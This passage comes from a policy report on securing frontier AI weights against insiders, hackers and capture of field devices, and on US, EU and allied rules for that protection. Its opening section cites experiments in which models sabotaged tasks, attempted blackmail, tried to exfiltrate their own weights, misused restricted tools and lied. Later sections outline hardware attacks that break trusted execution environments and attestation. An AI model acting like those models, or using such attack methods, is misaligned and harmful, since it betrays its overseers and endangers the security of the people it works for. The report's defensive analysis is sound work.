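The contractor's reported behaviour could still happen on a sealed network that has its own AI agents. Someone in a hurry might give an agent an administrator's password, and the agent could then do anything the administrator could. Pistillo and colleagues note that the Pentagon already lets staff build agents on GenAI.mil for use with its most sensitive unclassified data.

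### The model as an insider

Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argue that a model on a government network is itself an insider risk. American policy defines an insider by authorised access and the possibility of harm, whether or not the harm is intended. Models on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 have that access, and they can do harm by making mistakes or by pursuing goals that nobody gave them.

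The evidence for such goals comes mostly from experiments, in which models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail, reported information to outsiders without permission and tried to copy their own weights to another machine. Some have also secretly tried to access restricted tools, or lied about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in tests designed to provoke it doesn't necessarily carry over to ordinary use.

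They object that insider-threat rules don't cover models. Many policies refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so an agency can follow them fully without ever checking the model. They want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, block harmful actions and decide in advance what behaviour disqualifies a model from access. They also want further controls that hold even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring.

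Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call models "functionally indistinguishable" from human staff. A model can't walk out with a memory card or accept money from a foreign service. An agency can also record everything a model writes and repeat a test a thousand times, which no employee would tolerate. In other respects a model is riskier. If a document can trick one copy into revealing secrets, it can probably trick every other copy of the same version, whereas a spy has to recruit staff one at a time. A model that serves a whole headquarters may also read more secret material in a day than any analyst could.

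The risk that a model will help steal its own weights depends on what it can do besides answer questions. A model that only answers questions cannot open the file that holds its weights. An agent with administrative access to the servers might be able to, and could then help a human thief or follow instructions hidden in a document. The simplest precaution is to keep agents off the machines that store and load the weights.

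### Closing the remaining routes

Rules against removable media have a poor record when they depend on people obeying them. The Pentagon banned USB drives in 2008, and Manning was copying files onto discs little more than a year later. Computers without working ports or disc writers are safer. To bring data in, a site can use a data diode, which has a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so that data can travel only inward. Hostile code can still get in, but it can't send anything back through the diode. The model's answers need a separate way out, and the cap on outgoing data applies there.

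As far as the public record shows, Manning, Snowden and Martin each acted alone, which supports requiring two people for access to the weights. Searching staff at the door is less promising when the stolen file fits on a fingernail-sized memory card. Encryption probably helps more, if the keys stay inside tamper-resistant modules and no single administrator can use them.

Inspection found the Moscow bugs only after eight years, when the NSA had shipped the typewriters home to examine them. An AI chip with billions of transistors is far harder to check. A buyer can dismantle a few randomly chosen servers from each delivery, which may catch tampering with a whole batch but could easily miss a single altered machine. Signals are easier to check, because staff can run test code on the servers and measure what a receiver picks up outside the walls.

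The most useful precaution against AI attackers may be to run a strong model against the network first, as the NSA did. The Mythos test suggests that this finds flaws quickly. The agencies have not said how many of those flaws they then repaired, so it is unclear how much safer the network became.

A site with no known thefts may have failed to notice them, as Martin's employers did for about 20 years. A better test would extend the random-data trial of the capped connection to every other route. Some testers would have genuine badges and try to leave with a card. Others would hide harmless code in an update or a marked component in a delivery of servers. AI agents would start with an ordinary user's login and try to reach the weights.

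The more attempts a test team makes without success, the stronger the evidence that the defences hold. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, 30 in a row would all fail only about 4% of the time, so 30 failures would be decent evidence that the true chance is lower. Similar evidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and as good as a real attacker's, but no test team will match a state ready to spend $1 billion.

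The team should also record how long each planted device, program or accomplice goes unnoticed. Staff who find nearly all of them within days could probably catch a real intruder before much was lost. If most are still undetected when the test ends, the site may be relying on its air gap alone.

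## Whether a model can be recovered from captured equipment

Walls, guards and air gaps protect a model only while it stays in its building. Once an army puts a model on a drone or in a vehicle, an enemy may capture the equipment and study it in private for months. What the enemy could gain depends on which models fit on such equipment.

### What fits in the field

To run a language model at a useful speed, a computer must hold all the weights in its working memory. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, has a trillion weights, or two terabytes at 16 bits each. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) is a version that uses 4 bits per weight, which reduces its size by about 75%, to roughly 500 gigabytes.

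Field devices have much less memory than that. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin computers, used in robots and drones, have 8, 16 or 64 gigabytes and draw between 7 and 60 watts, according to Jetson AI Lab's *Introduction to Jetson*. NVIDIA says the newer Jetson AGX Thor has 128 gigabytes and needs up to 130 watts.

| Weights in the model | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Smallest of these computers that can hold the 4-bit version |
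|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4 GB | 1 GB | Orin Nano (8 GB) |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Orin Nano (8 GB) |
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | Orin NX (16 GB) |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | AGX Orin (64 GB) |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | None |

A drone could carry a trillion-weight model on a solid-state drive and read the weights as it needed them, but the model would run very slowly. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, which is 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. A drive that reads five gigabytes per second would take about three seconds per token, so a 500-token answer would take nearly half an hour. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would help, but not enough for a drone that has to react to what its camera sees.

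Vehicles can carry larger models than drones or laptops. Five Thor computers have 640 gigabytes of memory between them and draw at most 650 watts, which a command vehicle could easily supply. Connecting them would slow the model down, but in principle an army could already drive a model of Kimi's size towards the front. If the model were closed, whoever captured the vehicle could also get frontier weights. Losing a drone or a laptop exposes only a small model, and the same would be true of vehicles if defence models were limited in size, as some researchers propose.

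### What captors have learned from drones

The best-known capture of a modern drone happened in December 2011, when an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy spy aircraft, came down in Iran. Iran said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the drone and landed it, and that its engineers had extracted all the data. Nobody outside Iran has confirmed either claim. The United States acknowledged losing a drone near the border but disputed Iran's account, according to NDTV's *The Beast Of Kandahar*. In 2013 Iran released video that it said came from the drone, so it may have recovered at least some recordings.

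The evidence that Iran copied the airframe is better. After Israel shot down an Iranian drone in February 2018, Brigadier General Tomer Bar told reporters that Iran had "more or less duplicated" the RQ-170, but he declined to say how good the copy was. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone specialist, told Defense News (2018) that Iran had made two versions, one with a jet engine and one with a propeller. He wasn't sure which one Israel had hit, because the video showed no trail of hot air. American forces destroyed a jet version during strikes on Iran in 2026, according to UNN's *US destroyed Iranian Shahed-171, created after capture of secret RQ-170 drone*.

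A similar shape doesn't prove that Iran understood the original's software or could match its stealth. Because Iran had to build an aircraft, it didn't show its copy in flight until 2014, about three years after the capture, whereas someone who recovers a model's weights only has to copy a file.

Drones recovered in Ukraine are more relevant here. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian V2U, which it said could find and choose targets by itself. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reported that it contained a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites the V2U's lack of the radio parts an operator would need to control it as part of the evidence for its autonomy. Later in June the same agency described an upgraded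 Geran-2 attack drone with AI features (Litnarovych, in *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*).

Finding a chip doesn't prove what it was used for. Ukraine found a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile in August 2026, but *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, 2026) said only that its use "may indicate" AI.

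Investigators learned more from the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone. On 6 July 2026 one exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Operators had sent it towards the station, but its onboard software chose the final target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports on an investigation by *The New York Times* and says computers recovered from the attack and from intact test drones had no encryption. Investigators could read the terrain images the drones used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object they would attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the same investigation but says the computers came from other drones' wreckage.

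TechRadar had reported earlier that no independent laboratory had confirmed which chip the Molniya used. NVIDIA then identified its Jetson Orin from the newspaper's photographs. This establishes the type of hardware, but the description of the files still comes from Ukraine, which captured the equipment. Neither summary mentions anyone recovering the model's weights or running it. However, the drones probably carried weights that could be copied, since they flew without radio contact and had to do their own recognition. Anyone can buy a Jetson Orin from a reseller for several hundred dollars, so the investigators could also have run the files on an identical machine.

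### Protecting a device that may be captured

Encrypted storage would have stopped investigators from simply reading the Russian files, because a captor who finds a device switched off needs the key to unscramble the weights on its drive. A running device, however, has already decrypted the weights and loaded them into memory. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that weights on servers stay in the AI chip's memory for as long as the service runs, which makes them an unusually stable target. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that read a language model's weights from that memory without physical access, although the attacker already had a program running on the same chip. Copying the whole memory takes more than ten seconds, which is too slow to catch an encryption key that is there for less than a millisecond but fast enough to copy weights, which may stay there for days.

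Encryption also gives little protection if the key is on the same drive as the model. Keeping the key in a tamper-resistant module, or secure element, solves this problem. But a drone usually has to start without anyone typing a password, and if its secure element unlocks the model whenever the power comes on, it will also unlock it for an enemy who captures the drone. An army could instead load the key just before launch and hold it only in memory that loses its contents without power. A crash that disconnected the battery would then leave the model permanently locked, but a drone that landed intact and kept running would still have its weights unlocked.

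Attestation is a chip's signed proof of what code it is running. Headquarters can demand this proof before it sends the key that decrypts the model's weights, and refuse if someone has changed the software. This works well at a base before launch, but after launch it needs a radio link. If an enemy seizes the device while it is running, the device has already passed the check and received the key. Refusing to send another key won't remove the weights already in memory.

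A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts data before writing it to the memory chips beside it, so someone who captures the machine and reads those chips should see only scrambled data, even while the model is running. Cheap attacks have recently broken this protection on servers.

A tamper-detection system erases the decryption keys when its sensors detect someone opening the case or interfering with the chip. Erasing a key takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting 500 gigabytes of weights could take minutes. If the device is running, it also has to clear its working memory, which holds decrypted weights. The sensors need their own power, and they must distinguish an attack from a hard landing or they will disable equipment that troops depend on. American officials who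 doubted how much data Iran could extract from the RQ-170 cited its built-in precautions, but did not say publicly how these worked.

The surest way to protect the weights is to keep the model off equipment that could be captured, as OpenAI does by not deploying its models on field devices. But anyone who seizes a running terminal can still query the model until headquarters closes the account.

An army that loses many drones needs these protections to work almost every time. Suppose that tamper detection erases the keys in 95% of captures, and that each capture is independent. An enemy that captures one intact drone then has a 5% chance of getting the model. If it captures ten that all carry the same model, the chance is 40%, and with a hundred it is over 99%. The 95% figure is invented, but an army that uses cheap drones by the thousand should assume that the enemy will get the model on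 them sooner or later. Tamper protection makes more sense for a few command vehicles with large models.

### What AI chips lack

Under the draft SL5 standard, the chips that process frontier weights should have most of these protections. Each chip should have its own secure element, which the host computer can't read, and an identity key that the manufacturer builds in. The chip should control access to its own memory, accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and encrypt everything it sends to other chips. Thiergart and colleagues also want tamper protection to cover the cores that do the calculations, because data must be unencrypted while a chip computes with it.

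Current chips don't meet all of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues cite NVIDIA's Blackwell, which relies on a trusted execution environment in the computer's main processor to isolate its memory and verify its code. Anyone who breaks the main processor's protection may therefore be able to get round the AI chip's as well. They add that makers of commercial chips don't design against physical attacks, which a captor with a laboratory could carry out.

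Researchers have proposed better designs, such as Ascend-CC from 2024, which doesn't require trusting the main processor. But new security features take years to reach a product, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time. Their draft also puts the chips in shielded racks inside guarded buildings, and a vehicle with the same chips wouldn't have the building's protection.

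### Cheap attacks on protected memory

Since late 2024, academic researchers have shown that physical attacks on trusted execution environments can be surprisingly cheap:

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Server systems affected | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | $10 | AMD | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 memory | Intel considers physical attacks of this type out of scope |
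| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Recent Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5, with newer DDR5 memory | Intel's position is unchanged, and AMD plans no fix |

In the Battering RAM attack, the team that had earlier created BadRAM put a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory, and gained access to data that the processor should have protected. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of the team work, says that the attack leaves no trace and that software can't easily fix the weakness because it is in the hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack affects systems with DDR4, an older type of memory.

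Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of attack to DDR5 in *TEE.fail*. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. The attack exploits the way these processors encrypt the same data identically each time, which lets an observer recognise repeated values. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD's technology is not meant to stop physical attacks. This position is consistent for companies that sell to guarded data centres, but it leaves an army without a fix for servers it might lose.

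The most worrying result for military use is an attack on attestation, the process by which a processor proves it is genuine. Chuang and colleagues extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use for this. They could then forge the proof, and they passed NVIDIA's check while running programs with no protection. An enemy that captured a server might use the same method to trick a supplier into sending it the weights of a newer model. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting proofs only from particular processors in places known to be secure. An army could do this by keeping a list of approved machines and removing any it lost, provided it noticed the loss quickly and the list did not depend on a key the captor could copy.

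These published attacks extracted keys and bypassed checks on servers, but did not recover a frontier model. The researchers also had full control of working machines, whereas captured equipment might be wrecked. Jetson computers have their memory fixed to the same board as the processor, so attack equipment made for a server's memory slots would not fit. This doesn't show that field devices are safe, because a state laboratory can do far more than a hobbyist, and the Russian drones had no encryption to break.

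### What a small model gives away

A captor can learn a lot from a drone's model even if the frontier model is safe in a data centre. The code from the Molniya drone listed its targets, and the software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. Defenders who know this can cover the tanks or put out decoys. The terrain images may also show the drones' planned routes.

With the weights, a captor can test the model directly. An army could photograph its own vehicles under different nets, from different heights and at different times of day, and see when the model misses them. These blind spots may be the most useful thing to get from a captured drone, because the captor can exploit them without making any special input.

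Inputs that fool the captured model may also fool related ones, because models that share a base model or training data often rely on the same clues. If two models both recognise a tank mainly by its tracks, hiding the tracks may fool both. A small model distilled from a large one may also inherit some of the large one's mistakes. But the large model may use clues that the small one doesn't, such as a shadow or marks in the mud, in which case hiding the tracks won't fool it.

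How much this helps a captor depends on whether the captor can test which tricks carry over. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of the inputs that fool a captured drone's model also fool the army's frontier model, each independently of the others. A captor who could try 100 of them on the frontier model would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that worked. A captor who couldn't test them would have to pick one blindly, and it would fail 98% of the time. The real figure could be much higher than 2% for closely related models.

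A commercial version of the frontier model would give the captor a rough way to check. A captured small model and an ordinary subscription could therefore be more dangerous together than either alone. To reduce this risk, an army could build its drone models on a different base from the models at headquarters. It could also use several models across its drones, so that one trick would be less likely to work on all of them. It would then have more models to test and update.

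### Testing a capture

An army could test how well its devices protect a model after capture by giving some to a team that plays the enemy. The team should receive them in the states a real captor would find them in: switched off, damaged in a crash, still running on battery, or connected to headquarters. Some testers would have a week and $1,000 of equipment, and others six months in a well-equipped chip laboratory. For each device, they would record whether they could read its files, run the model, copy its weights, or do none of these.

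Meanwhile, ordinary troops should carry identical devices through heat, cold, rain and rough landings. If the tamper sensors stop the laboratory from recovering the model but also erase one device in twenty on a normal exercise, soldiers will probably find a way to disable the sensors.

Another team would get the small model's weights and a month to design patterns that fool it. They would put the patterns on real vehicles, photograph them from the air in different weather, and run the pictures through four models: the captured one, another built on the same base, an unrelated model of similar size, and the frontier model at headquarters. They would also test pictures of the same vehicles in ordinary camouflage, to measure how much more the special patterns fooled each model.

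If the patterns fooled the related model much more often than the unrelated one, using different base models would be worth the extra work. If they fooled both about equally often, different base models would give little protection, and the army would do better to replace its models often. If hardly any patterns worked once the vehicles were outdoors, a captor would gain more from finding the model's natural blind spots, which the army could also look for before sending the drones out.

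## Who should set and enforce the protection

An army can order tests like these on its own drones but not at the company that trained the model. No US federal law sets a minimum security standard for every developer of frontier models. Some people would let the companies decide how to protect their models. Others would put security requirements in Pentagon contracts, pass a binding law, or have the government itself protect the most capable models.

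### Companies, contracts, law or the state

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a conference on 4 June 2026 that AI companies "have a responsibility" to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Michael was worried about companies releasing "cyber weapons" such as Anthropic's Mythos, so he was talking about misuse, not theft. The case for also making companies responsible for preventing theft is that they are best placed to do it. A developer knows where its weights are and what its normal traffic looks like, and it can change its defences in a day. It also has a lot to lose if a rival gets an expensive model for free.

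The developer doesn't bear the whole loss when a model is stolen. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and the country another $9 billion. A security measure that costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points would save the company only $20 million a year on average, so the company has no commercial reason to pay for it. But the company and the country together would save $200 million a year. These figures are invented, but the company's loss would be smaller than the total loss whenever an army depends on a model that a company owns.

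The Pentagon can close part of the gap as a customer, by setting conditions without waiting for Congress and switching suppliers if they aren't met. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that national security now "runs on AI infrastructure it does not own". That dependence is a good reason for the government to use whatever bargaining power it has.

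But contracts bind only companies that want the work. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four frontier developers were worth up to $200 million each (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A company might well turn down that sum if it had to rebuild its data centres to get it. The Pentagon has also shut out Anthropic, so the Pentagon's contract terms have little influence over a company whose models a foreign state would want to steal.

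A law could bind every developer of a sufficiently capable model, including those that never sell to the military. A company that spent heavily on security would not lose ground to a careless American competitor. But models change every few months, and a law that specified defences could be out of date before it took effect. Congress could instead set a goal, such as withstanding a state intelligence service, and let an agency update the details. The agency would need people who understand the field. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained in June 2026 that the government had done "no hiring of experts" for its recent decisions on AI models, according to PYMNTS.

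The best argument for direct state protection is that a company can't search government records when it vets its staff. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers to vet staff well enough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the country could protect its models from the most capable states if it had to.

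State protection would also give the government more control over who uses the models. The government's record of protecting secrets is mixed, since Manning, Snowden and Martin all took classified material while holding security clearances.

### What American rules require

The United States has used a little of each approach, and has already withdrawn two of the stricter measures:

| Measure | Present force | Main concern | Whom it binds | Enforcement |
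|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control on model weights, January 2025 | Dropped in May 2025 | Transfer of weights abroad | Exporters of the largest closed models | Export licences |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | In force since December 2025 | Security of AI the Pentagon buys, including theft | The Pentagon, and suppliers through it | Contract terms |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure and reporting | Developers of large frontier models | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
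| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | In force | Mostly misuse in cyberattacks | Federal agencies | None for developers, who take part voluntarily |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | In force | Reliable supply of AI, with some help against theft | Agencies, and suppliers through them | Ending contracts |
| Commerce Department letter, 12 June 2026 | Lifted on 30 June 2026 | Misuse | Anthropic | Export licences |

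The January 2025 rule was the most direct attempt to control where weights go. A week before it left office, the Biden administration announced that companies would need a licence to export closed-weight models to most countries if the models were trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule would have governed business deals and overseas data centres, but it wouldn't have stopped spies, who don't apply for licences. At most, it would have given prosecutors another charge to bring after a theft.

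Congress chose the contract approach in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has gone through this annual military policy law, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists physical and cybersecurity requirements for buying AI systems among the act's most notable provisions. The act requires the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it acquires, including the weights, and to put them into its contracts. Suppliers therefore have nothing new to comply with until the Pentagon writes the terms, and the level of protection will depend on how strict those terms are.

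Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mentions theft by adversaries in its statement of policy, but its main provisions on frontier models are about hacking. The NSA's director uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The access must be protected against cyberattacks and disloyal insiders, but the order sets no such conditions for the developer's own servers. It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing.

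The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could decline to take part in a programme meant to improve security, and that the programme could itself attract attackers by gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems.

Three days after the order, President Trump signed a memorandum that does more about theft. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI, including against distillation. The government can share intelligence, help vet staff, test the company's systems by attacking them, and improve security at data centres. This partly addresses the doubts about private vetting, but companies can refuse the help.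 By the same date, the agencies had to draw up baseline security practices for their own AI systems.

Other parts of the memorandum could make theft harder to contain. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that discovered a theft might therefore need approval before shutting down the military copy. The White House also ordered exchanges that let agencies share models across several separate networks. These would help analysts but could also give an intruder on any of those networks a way to reach the shared models.

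The closest thing to a security duty for developers as a whole is a California law. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) says the law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a plan for managing risks and to report serious incidents. The largest developers must explain in the plan how they secure unreleased weights, but the law lets them decide how strong the protection should be. They have to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so they would not have to report a quiet theft by an intelligence service. In December 2025 Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers onerous.

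### The June letter and the unpublished framework

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the administration imposed an export licence requirement on Anthropic for its Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department did this with an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs permission for particular exports. Someone had reported a way round the models' safeguards that could give users unrestricted help with hacking. Mills writes that the requirement extended even to foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic inside the United States.

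Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. On 26 June the department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode "chaotic".

Mills describes the letter as the first time the United States applied export controls directly to model weights. The January 2025 rule had already covered weights, but Commerce dropped it before anyone had to comply, so the letter was probably the first such control that a developer had to obey. The letter was meant to stop misuse by customers. If it had stayed in force, it might also have made theft by insiders slightly harder, because foreign employees would have needed a licence to handle the models, but it would not have affected American employees who sold secrets.

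Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), Adam Conner argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as optional. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to set the conditions and let companies challenge the decision in court.

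In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework required by the June order, but did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The order describes a system for early access, so the framework may include no requirements for guarding model weights. If it does include them, outsiders can't check whether they are adequate or whether anyone follows them.

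The episode shows that the government can pressure developers without a new law, at least over when they release a model. Using the same pressure on security would be harder, because officials can easily see whether a company has released a model but would have to inspect its servers, staff and suppliers to know how well it protects one.

### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would impose legal requirements on developers or make it easier for them to defend themselves. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

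| Bill | Main concern | Whom it would bind | How it would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, 23 July 2026 | Theft and distillation | Nobody | Helps AI companies cooperate on defence |
| American AI Security Act, 18 September 2026 | Misuse | Developers of the most powerful models | Compulsory NSA review before release |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, October 2026 | Theft and reporting | AI contractors with Pentagon deals of $100 million or more | Pentagon regulations |
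| Defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 | Data security and reporting | Mostly the Pentagon | Pilot programmes and Pentagon policy |

Through the American AI Security Act, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, so that it can test whether they would help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The tests would not cover how well the models are protected from theft, so a model stored on poorly guarded servers could still pass.

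The October bill, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, addresses the problem much more directly. Vincent reports that it would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for large AI contractors. The contractors would have to say who has access to their weights, describe their security measures, and confirm at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and serious flaws or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days.

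Contractors must already report breaches of systems that hold the Pentagon's information. But a developer's original weights are its own property and may be on servers that hold no military data. The bill would require reports of breaches there too. With a prompt report, the Pentagon could start replacing the model at once instead of using it for years without knowing about the theft.

The bill has weaknesses too. Its security advice would be voluntary, so a contractor could report poor protection every 90 days without breaking the law. A start-up with a $50 million contract could hold weights worth stealing and still fall below the threshold. And a file naming everyone with access to the weights at every large contractor would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for people to recruit, so the Pentagon would have to guard it about as carefully as the weights.

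Banks has also worked with Senator Adam Schiff on the July bill. Existing law lets companies share information about cyber threats. According to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), the bill would help them work together against espionage, including model theft and distillation. This could be useful against distillers, because several companies together could spot a pattern that one might miss in its own share of the traffic.

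Some of these ideas could become law faster through the fiscal 2027 defence bill than through a separate bill. Each house had its own version by July, according to Field (2026) in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee would have created a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models quickly. In Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described a measure in the defence bill that would require government AI contractors to report possible insider threats.

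A December text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a pilot programme on automated data security for AI systems. Tools of this kind search a network for sensitive files and check who can open them. They could find a forgotten copy of a model's weights on a badly protected server, but a pilot programme would not require every contractor to use such tools.

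Another House AI bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, audit the security measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Even one independent audit would improve considerably on the rough estimates available now.

### Allies who depend on American models

When the United States restricts foreign access to a model, its allies lose access along with its enemies. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney described how the June letter left governments and businesses abroad looking for workarounds. Australia had already waited two months longer for Mythos Preview. During such a delay, Australian agencies have to defend their networks with weaker tools, while an attacker who has stolen or copied the model can already use it.

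Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, called the export controls "teething problems", but said the country should "build some agency" in AI. The Studies Centre doesn't think this should mean building a frontier model. It cites a forecast that training one will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and notes that France, Japan, South Korea and others have invested billions in AI without matching the leading American or Chinese models. It recommends that Australia push for trusted allies to get priority access. Alternatively, the most powerful models could go only to security agencies and vetted organisations. Britain is reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries, and leaders raised the matter on the sidelines of the G7 summit in June.

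Priority access through accounts would keep the weights in the United States, but it would add foreign users whose accounts a spy might take over. An ally that has just seen Washington switch off a model overnight may prefer to have its own copy. If the United States blocks foreign access, NATO's air-gapped Google cloud in Poland could probably keep running the models already installed there, although it might stop receiving new ones. Neither the developer nor the American government can directly vet the people who must protect each such copy. A ban meant to keep a model out of the wrong hands could therefore lead allies to demand arrangements that are harder to guard, or to rely on open-weight models from China.

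The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. This duty has applied since August 2025. From August 2026, the act lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Unlike California's law, which only requires companies to describe their protection, the EU's AI Act requires that protection to be adequate. "Adequate" is open to interpretation, however, and regulators may accept much less than a company would need to stop a state from stealing its model. The act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It can therefore require an American developer to protect the original model it sells in Europe, but the armed forces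 are responsible for protecting the copy on a military network.

### Routes to theft that no rule covers

Criminal law already forbids hacking and the theft of trade secrets, and prosecutors used it against Linwei Ding. But it punishes thieves only after they are caught, and it can do little about a foreign intelligence officer who never enters the country. Very few American rules require anyone to prevent the theft.

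The largest gap in federal rules is at the developers. A company with no Pentagon contract has no federal duty to protect its weights to any particular standard, vet the people who handle them, or tell the government if they are stolen. Many of its contractors have no such duty either. Neither of the June presidential documents would have required Anthropic or its contractor to prevent outsiders from accessing Mythos Preview.

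No federal rule requires developers to look for distillation. They have their own reasons to do so, and the government offers help to those that want it, but a developer that earns a lot from suspicious accounts could leave them open. No rule requires a company to protect the methods behind a model, either.

Rules for the military's own copies are less visible because much of the policy is secret. NSPM-11, for example, has a classified annex. The Pentagon has a long-standing policy of protecting critical technology in its weapons against tampering, which could cover a model on a drone if the programme's managers decide the model is critical. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention captured equipment or cap the data that can leave a system with frontier weights, although the baseline practices it orders could include a cap.
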